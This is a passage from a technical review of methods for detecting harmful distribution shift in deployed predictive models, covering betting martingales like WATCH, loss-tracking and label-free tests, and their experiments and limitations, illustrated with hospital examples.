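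When nothing is wrong, the p-values are uniform, and a bettor who always chooses e = −1 typically loses about 4.4% of their wealth per observation. After 100 observations, about 1% is left, and the bettor has to win the rest back once a shift occurs. WATCH instead uses the Composite Jumper, which spreads the wealth over the three bets and keeps moving some of it between them. It averages five versions that move wealth at different speeds. The fastest splits its wealth equally at every step, so its gains and losses cancel and its wealth stays at 1. The average therefore never falls below 0.2.

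WATCH also offers a less strict alarm, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. It calculates how much the wealth has grown since each earlier observation, adds up these growth factors, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. This tends to detect shifts sooner, but it guarantees only that the first false alarm comes after at least c observations on average. With c = 20,000 and 100 patients a day, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 200 days.

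### Where standard martingales fall short

Harmless shifts also break exchangeability. If younger patients become more common and the model predicts them more accurately, scores fall, p-values rise, and a bettor who chooses e = 1 profits. The hospital then gets an alarm even though the model's predictions have become more accurate on average.

Standard martingales can also miss harmful shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated them under label shift, with 50 runs per scenario. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales did not grow, because all the records came from the same shifted distribution and were therefore exchangeable. When the shift came a little later, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs, even though it cut accuracy by more than 10%. Starting with a calibration set from the source, as WATCH does, avoids the first failure.

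Standard martingales can also miss shifts because they add each new record to the set they compare later records with. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration patients, and every patient after the shift scores higher than all of them. The first p-values are close to 0. After 1,000 such patients, they make up half of the comparison set, so p-values spread between 0 and 0.5 and the average factor for e = −1 drops from 1.5 to 1.25. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

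### Betting against the weights

WATCH replaces the equal shares in the p-value with the shares from weighted conformal prediction. In the earlier example of nine calibration patients, older patients have four times the weight of younger ones, and a new older patient has 18.2% of the total. If this patient scores 8.5, the only larger score belongs to another older patient, who also has 18.2%. The p-value is then between 0.18 and 0.36, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 without weights. A large error is less surprising when older patients are more common, so it is weaker evidence of a problem.

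If covariate shift holds and the weights are exact, the weighted p-values are uniform and the bettor cannot expect to profit. A large wealth is therefore evidence against a combination of two claims: that the distribution of labels given inputs is unchanged, and that the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues implement the test as follows:

1. At deployment, the main martingale uses equal weights, like a standard one. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and scores each new patient by the distance to the nearest earlier ones.
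2. When the input martingale passes a preset threshold, adaptation starts. A classifier, either logistic regression or a neural network, learns to separate source inputs from new ones and updates the density ratio with every patient.
3. From then on, the calibration set stays fixed. WATCH uses the current weights for both the prediction sets and the p-values.
4. If the main martingale passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm and recommends retraining.

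The main martingale needs every patient's true label, because each score compares the label with the prediction. The input martingale needs no labels, so adaptation can start within days, but there is no evidence about whether it is working until the labels arrive.

Step 3 has a drawback under gradual drift. The fixed calibration set includes everyone who arrived before adaptation started, and WATCH treats them all as source patients. After an abrupt change, this may add a few hundred shifted patients to the set. Under slow drift, the input martingale may take much longer to pass its threshold, so more of the drift ends up in the data meant to represent the source.

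How fast the evidence grows depends on how much the scores change and how well the bettor chooses the stakes. In the age example where the model's error among older patients doubles, the weights imply an error of 12.5%, while the true error is 22.5%. If the score is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the average p-value falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. A bettor who always chose e = −1 would typically need more than 3,000 labelled patients to reach a wealth of 100. Staking only half the wealth each time would cut this to about 350. Strategies that spread wealth over several bets help partly because nobody knows the right stake in advance.

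### Which shifts count as harmful

*WATCH* defines a benign shift as one that leaves the weighted p-values independent and uniform. Coverage is then exactly right at every nominal level. This definition is stricter than allowing a fixed tolerance for error or coverage. It also counts excess coverage as harm, because the prediction sets are then less informative than they could be. If a new treatment made outcomes easier to predict and 90% intervals began to cover 97% of patients, WATCH could raise an alarm.

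Taken literally, this definition would count almost every shift as harmful, because estimated weights are never exactly right. But small errors in the weights may never trigger an alarm, because a bettor who always chooses e = −1 gains in the long run only if the average p-value falls below about 0.46.

Some seriously harmful shifts can also escape detection. The factor 1 + e(p − 0.5) is linear in p, so a bettor can profit only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that linear scores give no signal when a distribution spreads out symmetrically. The same applies to WATCH. Suppose a shift makes some patients harder to predict and others easier, so that 20% of the p-values fall below 0.1, 20% fall above 0.9, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Prediction sets with a nominal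 coverage of 90% now miss 20% of labels, twice as many as they should. But the average p-value is still 0.5, so the factor averages 1 whatever the value of e. If the p-values are independent, the chance of ever raising an alarm at c = 100 remains at most 1%.

A concept shift can even leave the distribution of scores unchanged, so no betting strategy would detect it. Pournaderi makes this point about a one-off test that compares reweighted source scores with scores from a labelled target sample. For example, if a model used to overestimate blood pressure by 5 units and now underestimates it by 5, the absolute errors stay the same. Changes in different groups can also cancel. If the error rises from 5% to 20% among younger patients and falls from 20% to 5% among older ones, the overall error in an evenly split population stays at 12.5%.

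WATCH is designed to make an alarm more likely when a new patient holds so much of the weight that the prediction set contains every label. In these cases it leaves out the random fraction and uses the lowest p-value in the range. The older patient who scored 8.5 would get a p-value of 0.18 instead of one between 0.18 and 0.36. If every new patient held an 18% share, this rule alone would lower the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.41.

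The penalty has a practical purpose, since a hospital should know when its prediction sets have become useless. But it makes the p-values non-uniform even if covariate shift holds and the weights are exact, so the 1/c limit on false alarms no longer applies when there is this little overlap. An alarm may then mean only that the calibration set has too few patients like the new ones.

### Diagnosing the cause

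WATCH uses its two martingales to suggest what kind of shift has occurred:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Benign covariate shift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sepsis model whose only input is age. A shift towards young adults, who are well represented in the source and easier to predict, is benign. A shift to a much older population than the source contained is an extreme covariate shift. A new microbe that affects children especially severely causes a concept shift.

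The rule fails when a concept shift arrives together with a change in the inputs. In the earlier age example, more patients are older, and a change in treatment doubles the model's error among them. The input martingale detects the change in age, and the classifier estimates the right weights for it. The main martingale then grows because the model makes more errors than those weights imply. WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift, although the effective sample size is adequate at 64% and the change in treatment caused the extra errors. Many real shifts combine both kinds of change, as the earlier tabular comparisons showed.

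The mistake could lead to the wrong repair. After an extreme covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, and the hospital mainly needs labelled patients of the new kind. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are misleading, and adding them to the training data could slow recovery. If the data pass the overlap checks described earlier, lack of overlap is an unlikely explanation for the alarm.

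Poor weights can cause the same confusion. In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues chose source and target inputs that no straight boundary could separate. Logistic regression could not estimate the density ratio, so coverage rose well above its target and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the ratio instead, WATCH adapted to the same shift and raised no alarm. The diagnosis rule would classify the first case as an extreme covariate shift, but the hospital would only have needed a better classifier. Pournaderi draws the same conclusion about the one-off test, where a rejection shows that either the covariate shift assumption or the weights are wrong, but not which.

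An alarm without a detected input change is also weak evidence of a concept shift. The input martingale may be slow to react, especially when inputs have many dimensions and a change in a few of them barely affects the distance to the nearest neighbour. If the main martingale reaches its threshold first, WATCH will report a concept shift even if only the inputs changed.

For classification problems, *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) divides the evidence between two martingales. One compares each record only with earlier records that have the same label, so it ignores changes in label frequencies. The other uses only the labels. If the data are exchangeable, the two sequences of p-values are independent, so the product of the two martingales is also a valid martingale. Its first factor measures evidence of changes in the inputs that go with each label, and its second measures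 evidence of changes in label frequencies.

On 9,298 handwritten digits, the same-label martingale reached about 10^10 and the label martingale more than 10^18, which is strong evidence of both kinds of change. Their product far exceeded the best earlier result on this dataset. WATCH's two martingales are not factors of a single total in this way, so they cannot measure how much each cause contributes to a mixed shift.

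However, Vovk's method cannot simply replace WATCH's rule. It requires a limited number of possible labels, which rules out predicting blood pressure. Vovk also defines "concept shift" as a change in the inputs given the label, the reverse of the meaning used here. As a population ages, patients with a given disease usually become older too, so the same-label martingale could raise an alarm over an ordinary covariate shift.

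### Experiments on tabular data

Prinster and colleagues tested whether WATCH avoids unnecessary alarms on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has 33,005 records and 107 inputs. They trained a small neural network on a third of the data and used another third for calibration. The monitor then received 3,000 test records in sequence. After the 500th, the researchers resampled the remaining records to favour younger and better-educated people, whose spending they expected to be easier to predict.

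Ordinary 90% intervals covered more than 90% of the records after this shift, and standard martingales raised alarms under both kinds of alarm rule. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm. Results were similar on a bike-rental dataset with a shift to colder, windier days and on a dataset of superconducting materials. These results are averages over 200 runs, so they do not show how many individual runs raised a false alarm.

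The researchers then created concept shifts by changing the labels as a function of certain inputs. They compared WATCH with the loss-tracking tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which check directly whether the miss rate has risen. The table gives the average number of observations between the shift and the alarm. The anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while the others allow one per 20,000 observations on average:

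| Dataset | WATCH, anytime-valid | Loss tracking, anytime-valid | WATCH, average limit | Loss tracking, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike rental | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH was three to five times faster than the loss-tracking test under the anytime-valid rule. It has more information because it uses the rank of every score, while the loss-tracking test uses only whether each set missed. With the average limit on false alarms, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. On the bike data, loss tracking was faster, but by much less than the margin of error.

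The weights did not contribute to this speed. Standard martingales took 114.8, 192.4 and 169.7 observations on the three datasets, almost the same as WATCH. This is expected because the researchers changed the labels and not the inputs, so the weights had little to correct. The argument for weighting is therefore that it avoids unnecessary alarms.

WATCH also needs less computation. In a timing test on the medical data, its anytime-valid version took 0.38 seconds, compared with 7.65 seconds for loss tracking. For the rule with an average limit, WATCH took 0.73 seconds and loss tracking took 81.75. The running time of that loss-tracking method grows with the square of the number of observations, while WATCH's grows linearly.

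Another experiment on the medical data tested the diagnosis rule on a benign covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift. On average over 200 runs, the two martingales behaved as the rule predicts in all three cases. Each case involved only one kind of shift, so the experiment does not cover the combination for which the rule fails. All the tabular shifts were also abrupt, so the experiments show how WATCH recovers from a single change but not how it performs under continuing drift, when the weights are always slightly out of date.

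### Experiments on corrupted images

The image experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruption such as added brightness. In one series, the researchers increased the severity in steps. With mild brightness changes and more than half of the images clean, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At medium severity with 40% clean images, WATCH's wealth grew but stayed below the alarm threshold. At the highest severity with 30% clean images, WATCH raised an alarm.

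Averages over all types of corruption, with WATCH first and the standard martingale second in each cell, were:

| Images | Detection delay | Unnecessary alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 156.4 / 285.3 | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 188.0 / 176.5 | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 163.6 / 175.2 | – | 3.8 / 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 129.7 / 170.3 | – | 0.9 / 1.2 |

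WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale. It missed slightly more shifts on MNIST and on mildly corrupted photographs, and slightly fewer on the rest. Slightly more misses are plausible for mild shifts, because weights that adapt to a change also remove some of the evidence for it. The alarm figures are average counts over ten runs, without a total, so they do not give the probability of a false or missed alarm.

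The design may also have favoured WATCH. The researchers mixed clean and corrupted images to improve the weight estimates, so WATCH's validation set could contain corrupted images before the shift began. A hospital rarely has examples of a future shift to include in its calibration data. No one appears to have independently replicated the tabular or image experiments yet.

### The correction to the theory

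*WATCH* appeared at ICML in 2025. Its false-alarm guarantee requires the weighted p-values to be independent as well as uniform, and the first four versions of the paper claimed that this held for any distribution of the data. The fifth version withdraws the claim and adds a condition called bag sufficiency. Prinster and colleagues say they discovered the gap while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory.

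Bag sufficiency means that each new record may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The proof works backwards in time. Given the full collection of records without their order, the last p-value is uniform, by the same argument that justifies weighted prediction sets. We then condition on which record came last, which leaves a collection with one record fewer. Under bag sufficiency, the last record gives no information about the order of the earlier ones, so the previous p-value is still uniform. The argument repeats back to the first record.

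An example with three observations shows what goes wrong without the condition. Each observation is 0 or 1, and its value is also its score. The first two are fair coin flips. If they are equal, the third is another fair flip, but if they differ, the third repeats the second. The third observation is therefore 1 after 0, 1 and 0 after 1, 0, so it depends on the order of the first two values as well as on the values themselves.

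With the exact weights, each of the three p-values is uniform on its own, but the second gives information about the order of the first two observations. If they are 0, 1, it is always below 0.5, because the second score is larger, and if they are 1, 0, it is always above 0.5. A second p-value below 0.5 therefore makes it more likely that the third observation will be a 1, which has a small p-value. In that case the third p-value averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who waits for a second p-value below 0.5 and then chooses e = −1 gains 8.3% on average from the next bet. The wealth then grows on average even though the tested hypothesis is true, and the limit of 1/c no longer holds.

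The correction does not affect the main application. WATCH's covariate-shift hypothesis assumes that patients are independent, and independent records satisfy bag sufficiency even if their distribution drifts. However, real streams often lack independence. Repeated records from one patient, or an outbreak in which today's cases resemble yesterday's, could trigger an alarm even when the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

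### Reusing the calibration set

The corrected theorem still does not fully cover the version of WATCH that Prinster and colleagues tested. Computing exact weights would require considering every way of dividing the records into old and new. WATCH uses only swaps between the newest patient and one in the fixed calibration set. It compares every later patient with that same set, which avoids contamination but makes the p-values dependent. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem applies directly only to the first patient after adaptation starts.

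Kuang and Xia work out this dependence exactly for unweighted data. With nine calibration patients, a new patient has a 10% chance of scoring higher than all of them. If that happens, the next patient's chance rises to 2/11, or about 18%, because the first high score suggests that the calibration scores were low by chance. In general, with n calibration patients, the chance that the t-th new score falls in a particular gap between calibration scores is (k + 1)/(n + t), where k is the number of earlier new scores in that gap.

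Prinster and colleagues keep the guarantee by assuming that the calibration set is large enough for its scores to have exactly the source distribution. An alarm can then also mean that the calibration set was too small. The alternative is to draw a fresh calibration set for every new patient, which restores independence but requires far more labelled data.

The large-sample assumption matters more the longer the monitor runs. With 1,000 unweighted calibration patients, chance typically moves the average p-value about 0.009 away from 0.5. Even with no shift, a bettor who knew the ideal stake for exploiting this bias would reach a wealth of 100 after about 9,000 patients, or three months at 100 patients a day. WATCH's cruder bets would gain more slowly from so small a bias, if at all. But with 100 calibration patients the bias is typically about 0.03, and uneven weights usually make it larger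 for a given number of patients.

Two recent methods remove the need for this assumption when there are no weights. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes one by Shaer and colleagues, which deducts an allowance for uncertainty in the calibration set from the bettor's winnings. With 1,000 calibration patients and 95% confidence, a standard version of this deduction lets a bet make money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043. The chance of a false alarm at c = 100 is then at most about 6%, made up of 5% for an unrepresentative calibration set and 1% for the betting.

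Kuang and Xia's bettor instead bets against the exact probabilities from their formula, which keeps the limit at 1% without a charge. In their simulations, this method reached 80% detection sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method in every setting taken from the earlier paper. A version that bets on p-values near either extreme also detected symmetric shifts that the earlier method almost always missed. But they prove that a small calibration set limits the power of any method that works for all distributions, however long the monitoring continues, because a slight shift can look the same as an unlucky calibration sample.

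Monitors also tend to detect shifts more slowly the longer they have run without one. WATCH's concept shifts came only 100 observations after deployment, so the delays in the table may be too optimistic for a system that has worked well for a year. In tests by Liu, Prinster and Orabona, the typical delay of Shaer and colleagues' method grew about ninefold when 4,000 unshifted observations came first. This is partly because the bettor loses wealth while nothing is wrong. Under constant bets with e = −1, a bettor facing 4,000 uniform p-values and then p-values of 0.05 would need about 500 further observations to reach a wealth of 100, compared with 13 if the p-values were 0.05 from the start.

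Their remedy divides the initial wealth among many bettors, who each start betting at a different time and hold cash until then. The bettor who starts right after the shift has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the initial wealth. If that share is about 1/4,000, it must grow 400,000-fold to bring the total to 100, which takes about 35 observations with factors of 1.45. After 4,000 to 8,000 unshifted observations, this method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods did. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with an anytime-valid limit on false alarms can avoid this growth.

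None of these three methods uses importance weights. They test for any change in a score's distribution, so they would raise alarms over the benign shifts that WATCH adapts to. Extending their guarantees to estimated density ratios would require accounting for errors in the weights as well as chance variation in the calibration set.

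## Testing for harm directly, with and without labels

A monitor can test directly whether the model's loss has risen, which lets it ignore harmless shifts without importance weights. If labels are available, this test needs very few assumptions about the shift. Without labels, the monitor must infer the loss from the inputs, so it again misses most concept shift.

### Tracking the average loss

The loss-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which WATCH outpaced in its own experiments, starts from the hypothesis that the target error is at most the source error plus a tolerance. Nobody knows either error exactly, so the test uses a confidence bound for each:

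1. The user picks a loss with a fixed range, a tolerance, and a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, say 5%. Each bound gets half of that limit.
2. Held-out source data give an upper bound on the source error. This bound is computed once.
3. After each new label, the monitor updates a lower bound on the target error. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that all of them hold at the same time with a probability of at least 97.5%.
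4. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the hypothesis is true, a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, which has a probability of at most 5%.

Ordinary confidence bounds would not work in step 3, because each one holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, and every new check adds another chance of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated continuous checking with a 10% limit on the error rate, and a bound based on the normal approximation soon exceeded that limit. Correcting for the number of checks fixes this but gives looser bounds than a confidence sequence.

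The source data also limit what the test can detect. In one of their simulations, the upper bound on source error was about 2.5 percentage points above the error measured on 1,000 held-out examples. With the same margin, a measured source error of 8% and a tolerance of two points, the lower bound must exceed 12.5% for an alarm. In the age example, the move to half older patients raises the true error to exactly 12.5%. This is harmful by the hospital's definition, but the test has at most a 2.5% chance of ever detecting it. A larger held-out sample would narrow the margin. The hospital could also set an absolute limit on the error, which would need no source bound.

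Under gradual drift, the test applies to the average error since deployment. The records must be independent, but each can come from a different distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a drift in which the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by ten points after every 200 observations. The test consistently detected the harm.

Averaging over the whole period makes the test slow to detect a late change. If the error is 8% for the first 1,000 patients and 22.5% afterwards, the average takes another 450 patients to reach 12.5%. If the error rose after 10,000 patients instead, it would take another 4,500. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but it controls only the average time to a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one.

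Their image experiments show why it helps to measure harm directly. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line or moved sideways. With a tolerance of ten points, only the sideways movement was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. In another test, only the most severe of three levels of fog on photographs consistently reduced the coverage of 90% prediction sets by more than five points. Fog did less harm to the larger sets built for 95% coverage.

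### Betting on the current loss

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the expected loss exceeds a fixed limit ε at any moment, not just on average since deployment. The test works like the betting in WATCH, but the bets are on the loss itself. Each observed loss z, between 0 and 1, multiplies the bettor's wealth by

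1 + λ(z − ε),

where the bettor chooses the stake λ from past losses only. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to δ.

The stake comes from the mean m and variance v of past losses:

λ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε). Suppose the hospital sets ε at 12.5%, the error that reweighting predicted for the older population, and the true error is 22.5%. The formula gives a stake of about 0.54. Each wrong diagnosis then multiplies the wealth by 1.47, and each correct one by 0.93. The wealth typically reaches 100 after about 140 labelled patients. It would take somewhat longer in practice, because the bettor has to learn the error rate along the way.

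The bettor stakes nothing while the past average is below the limit, so it loses little during a long good period. But after 1,000 patients with an error of 8%, it again takes 450 patients at 22.5% to raise the average to the limit, and betting starts only then. Timans and colleagues therefore use a sliding window of recent losses, which reacts sooner but, they note, can also make false alarms more likely.

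The guarantee doesn't require independent records, because the limit applies to the expected loss given everything observed so far. As a result, if one hospital patient appears repeatedly and the model keeps getting that patient wrong, the high expected loss on the next record counts as a violation even if the average error is acceptable.

The experiments used a 10% limit on both the loss and the probability of a false alarm. One simulated a growing share of outliers among photographs. The other two used data that drifted naturally, namely satellite images from five years after the training period and sensor data from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. On the satellite images, the miss rate of the prediction sets fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply. Just comparing the observed average loss with the limit caused some premature alarms in all three settings.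 The betting test had the shortest delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee.

Timans and colleagues also show how this test relates to adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts prediction sets after each hit or miss. Both add up the differences between the observed loss and its limit, but the adaptive method uses the total to resize the sets instead of raising an alarm. Because this resizing keeps the miss rate near its limit even when the model fails, a hospital that runs both should apply the test to sets built at a fixed nominal level.

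With labels, either test can detect any concept shift that raises the monitored loss far enough for long enough. Both miss changes whose effects on that loss cancel out. For example, if missed diagnoses rise from 2% to 6% of patients while false positives fall from 6% to 2%, the error rate stays at 8%. A hospital that cares more about missed diagnoses needs to monitor them separately or give them a higher loss.

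### Waiting for labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, justify their method by saying that immediate labels are not feasible in fields such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring, but they do not measure the delay. The experiments with labelled tests described above released labels at once or in small batches, so they do not show how well the tests would work with the delays in a real hospital.

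Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late and in batches, but late labels delay the alarm. In the earlier example, a model predicts death within 30 days for 100 patients a day. A test that needs 140 labels has enough patients in less than two days, but their outcomes are complete only 30 days later. A faster test would therefore shorten the delay by less than two days.

Using each label as soon as it is known would introduce bias. A death on day three is known on day three, but survival is known only on day 30, so the first labels would all be deaths. The hospital has to wait until it knows the outcome of every patient in a group, or monitor a different outcome that is available sooner.

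Labels can also be missing permanently. If staff confirm the diagnosis only for patients whom the model flags, the cases it misses never enter the test for harm. Checking a random sample of patients avoids this problem. At ten patients a day, collecting 140 labels takes two weeks, but they represent all patients.

### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, present the Detectron, a test that needs labels only from the source. It relies on the fact that source data determine a classifier's predictions well only on inputs similar to the source. Elsewhere, two classifiers that are equally accurate on the source can give different answers. The test works as follows:

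1. Train a second classifier of the same type to fit the source labels while contradicting the deployed model on a batch of new inputs. With ten new inputs, each contradiction gets a weight of 1/11, so all ten together count for less than one correct source label.
2. Train further classifiers to contradict the deployed model on the remaining new inputs. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts.
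3. Repeat both steps with a batch of unseen source inputs, to find out how much disagreement is possible without a shift.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate is significantly higher on the new inputs.

The theory covers a version that trains on one part of the new batch and counts disagreements on the rest. Suppose it counts them on ten new inputs and ten source inputs. If the inputs have not shifted, both counts have the same distribution and tie with probability at least 17.6%. The new inputs then have the higher count with probability at most 41.2%, so a probability above 41.2% would prove that the inputs have shifted.

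In practice, the theorem does not apply directly, because the Detectron trains on the whole batch; splitting ten inputs would leave too few. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the inputs have shifted, not that error has increased. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron outperformed existing tests on image and tabular data, particularly with very few new inputs. It can work with as few as ten, whereas they cite about 200 for an effective earlier method.

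If only the relation between inputs and labels changes, the new batch has the same distribution as the source batch, and the two disagreement rates match on average. Ginsberg and colleagues accept this limit, noting that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. The Detectron also tests only a single batch, so repeating it every week would increase the chance of a false alarm unless the hospital corrected for the number of tests.

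### Predicting where the model is wrong

Amoukou and colleagues adapt the loss-tracking test by replacing the true errors with predicted ones. A second model, the error estimator, learns from labelled source data which inputs the main model tends to get wrong. It has to rank most high-error inputs above low-error ones, but it does not have to predict the size of each error well. The researchers choose a cut-off that flags as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs flagged.

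Suppose the estimator flags 10% of source patients, made up of 8% that the main model gets wrong and 2% that it gets right. The model also gets another 4% wrong that the estimator doesn't flag. Later, the estimator flags 25% of new patients. The monitor subtracts the 2 percentage points of false flags measured on the source, which gives a lower bound of 23% on the model's error rate for new patients. It then allows for chance, as the labelled test does.

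The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags make up no larger a share of all patients than they did in the source data. This assumption can fail even when the estimator is as reliable as before. If flags rise from 10% to 25% of patients and a fifth of them are still false, false flags rise from 2% to 5% of patients. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings.

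Their experiments on four tabular datasets used more than 7,000 artificial shifts. The error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Using American census data, the researchers trained a separate model for each state to predict income in 2014, then applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

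Concept shift, a change in the labels that go with given inputs, may explain many of the misses. The error estimator uses only inputs, so such a change does not affect the number of flags. Liu and colleagues attributed most of the lost accuracy to concept shift when they moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico.

### Models that update themselves

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model's parameters using unlabelled inputs. One method, TENT, makes a network's predictions on each new batch more confident. This can restore accuracy under a shift, but it can also lead to collapse, where the network assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes.

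*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Amoukou and colleagues to models updated at test time. The test compares the average loss of the successive updated models with the original model's loss on source data. It flags an input when the probability the current model gives its most likely class falls below a cut-off, so it needs no separate error estimator. Updates change the model's overall confidence, so the monitor resets the cut-off after each one, using the updated model's errors on labelled source data.

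Its assumption is also weaker. A model's error rate equals the share of inputs flagged, minus false flags, plus unflagged errors. The monitor's estimate is therefore a valid lower bound as long as any increase in false flags is no larger than the share of unflagged errors. In the example above, false flags rise by three percentage points and unflagged errors make up 4% of inputs, so the lower bound of 23% is valid and the true error is 24%.

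Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on four adaptation methods, with a tolerance of five points and a false-alarm limit of 20%. It raised an alarm within 25 steps when the photographs contained heavy noise. It raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images whose error rose gradually but stayed within the tolerance. In a comparison on photographs with increasing noise, the monitor's bound was close to the one computed with true labels. Amoukou and colleagues' bound was far too loose for classification error, and its assumption failed.

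The researchers caused a collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy photographs. They set the tolerance at 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. After a few updates, the network put every photograph in the same class. The error rose steeply, and the monitor detected the rise shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the monitor raised no alarm.

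A monitor based on the model's own confidence can detect this failure, probably because the cut-off is reset. A collapsed model also gets nearly all the labelled source photographs wrong, so the best cut-off flags almost everything, however confident the model is. By the same reasoning, the monitor could miss an update that leaves the model accurate on source data but confidently wrong on new inputs.

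The monitor also failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because their confidence varied too little between inputs. Measuring each input's distance from the nearest class worked better for these methods. Without labels, users cannot check whether the assumption holds for their own system. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged also leaves the model's updates and confidence unchanged, so the monitor cannot detect it.

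### Alarms when accuracy has barely changed

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, show how often label-free detectors react to harmless shifts. They study tabular foundation models, networks trained on millions of synthetic tables. Such a model takes a labelled table as context and predicts labels for new rows without further training.

The researchers compared 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. On census data where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on nearly every batch.

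Their own method, CALD, builds on the idea behind the Detectron. It briefly adjusts the model's final layers to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while fitting a set of labelled source examples. If the new inputs resemble the source, the two aims conflict and the loss on the source examples stays high. An unusually low loss is therefore a sign of shift. The table gives simple averages of the published rates over the seven datasets in each group:

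| Detector | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel comparison of the inputs | 17% | 94% |
| Distance to the nearest source inputs | 14% | 86% |
| Model's confidence in its top class | 45% | 95% |
| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 64% | 76% |
| CALD on the model TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD on the model TabICL | 57% | 95% |

The first two rows show why monitoring the inputs alone is risky. These detectors catch most harmful shifts mainly because they raise an alarm at nearly every shift. CALD on TabICL has the best combination of the two rates in this table, but it is only modestly better than the model's own confidence, which takes almost no computation. CALD also raised an alarm on nearly every batch of two benign datasets, for both models. The results may slightly overstate CALD's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning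 rate using known shifted data, though they report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

The threshold for calling a shift harmful also matters. Four of the seven "benign" shifts reduced accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points, so a hospital that tolerates a drop of at most two points would want an alarm for them.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this kind can detect harm perfectly. The model's accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where it is wrong, but the detectors also respond to movement elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues exclude label shift and concept shift from the method's scope.

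### Confirming the weights before using them

A hospital that decides to reweight could first check that the weights suit its new patients. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, offers a sequential method for this that needs no target labels. It reverses the usual burden of proof. Most tests look for evidence of a difference, so a small sample can pass simply because it is small. Choi's method confirms the weights only when there is enough evidence that any remaining difference is small:

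1. The hospital fixes the weights before monitoring starts. It also chooses the quantities that should match, such as the share of older patients or the average of a blood test, and a tolerance for each.
2. The weighted source data give the average of each quantity that the weights imply.
3. As new patients arrive, a confidence sequence gives a range of plausible target averages for each quantity.
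4. The method confirms balance once every range lies entirely within its tolerance.

If any quantity is truly out of tolerance, the probability that the hospital ever confirms balance is at most a chosen limit, however often it checks. When the source averages are estimates, the hospital must narrow the tolerances to allow for their uncertainty.

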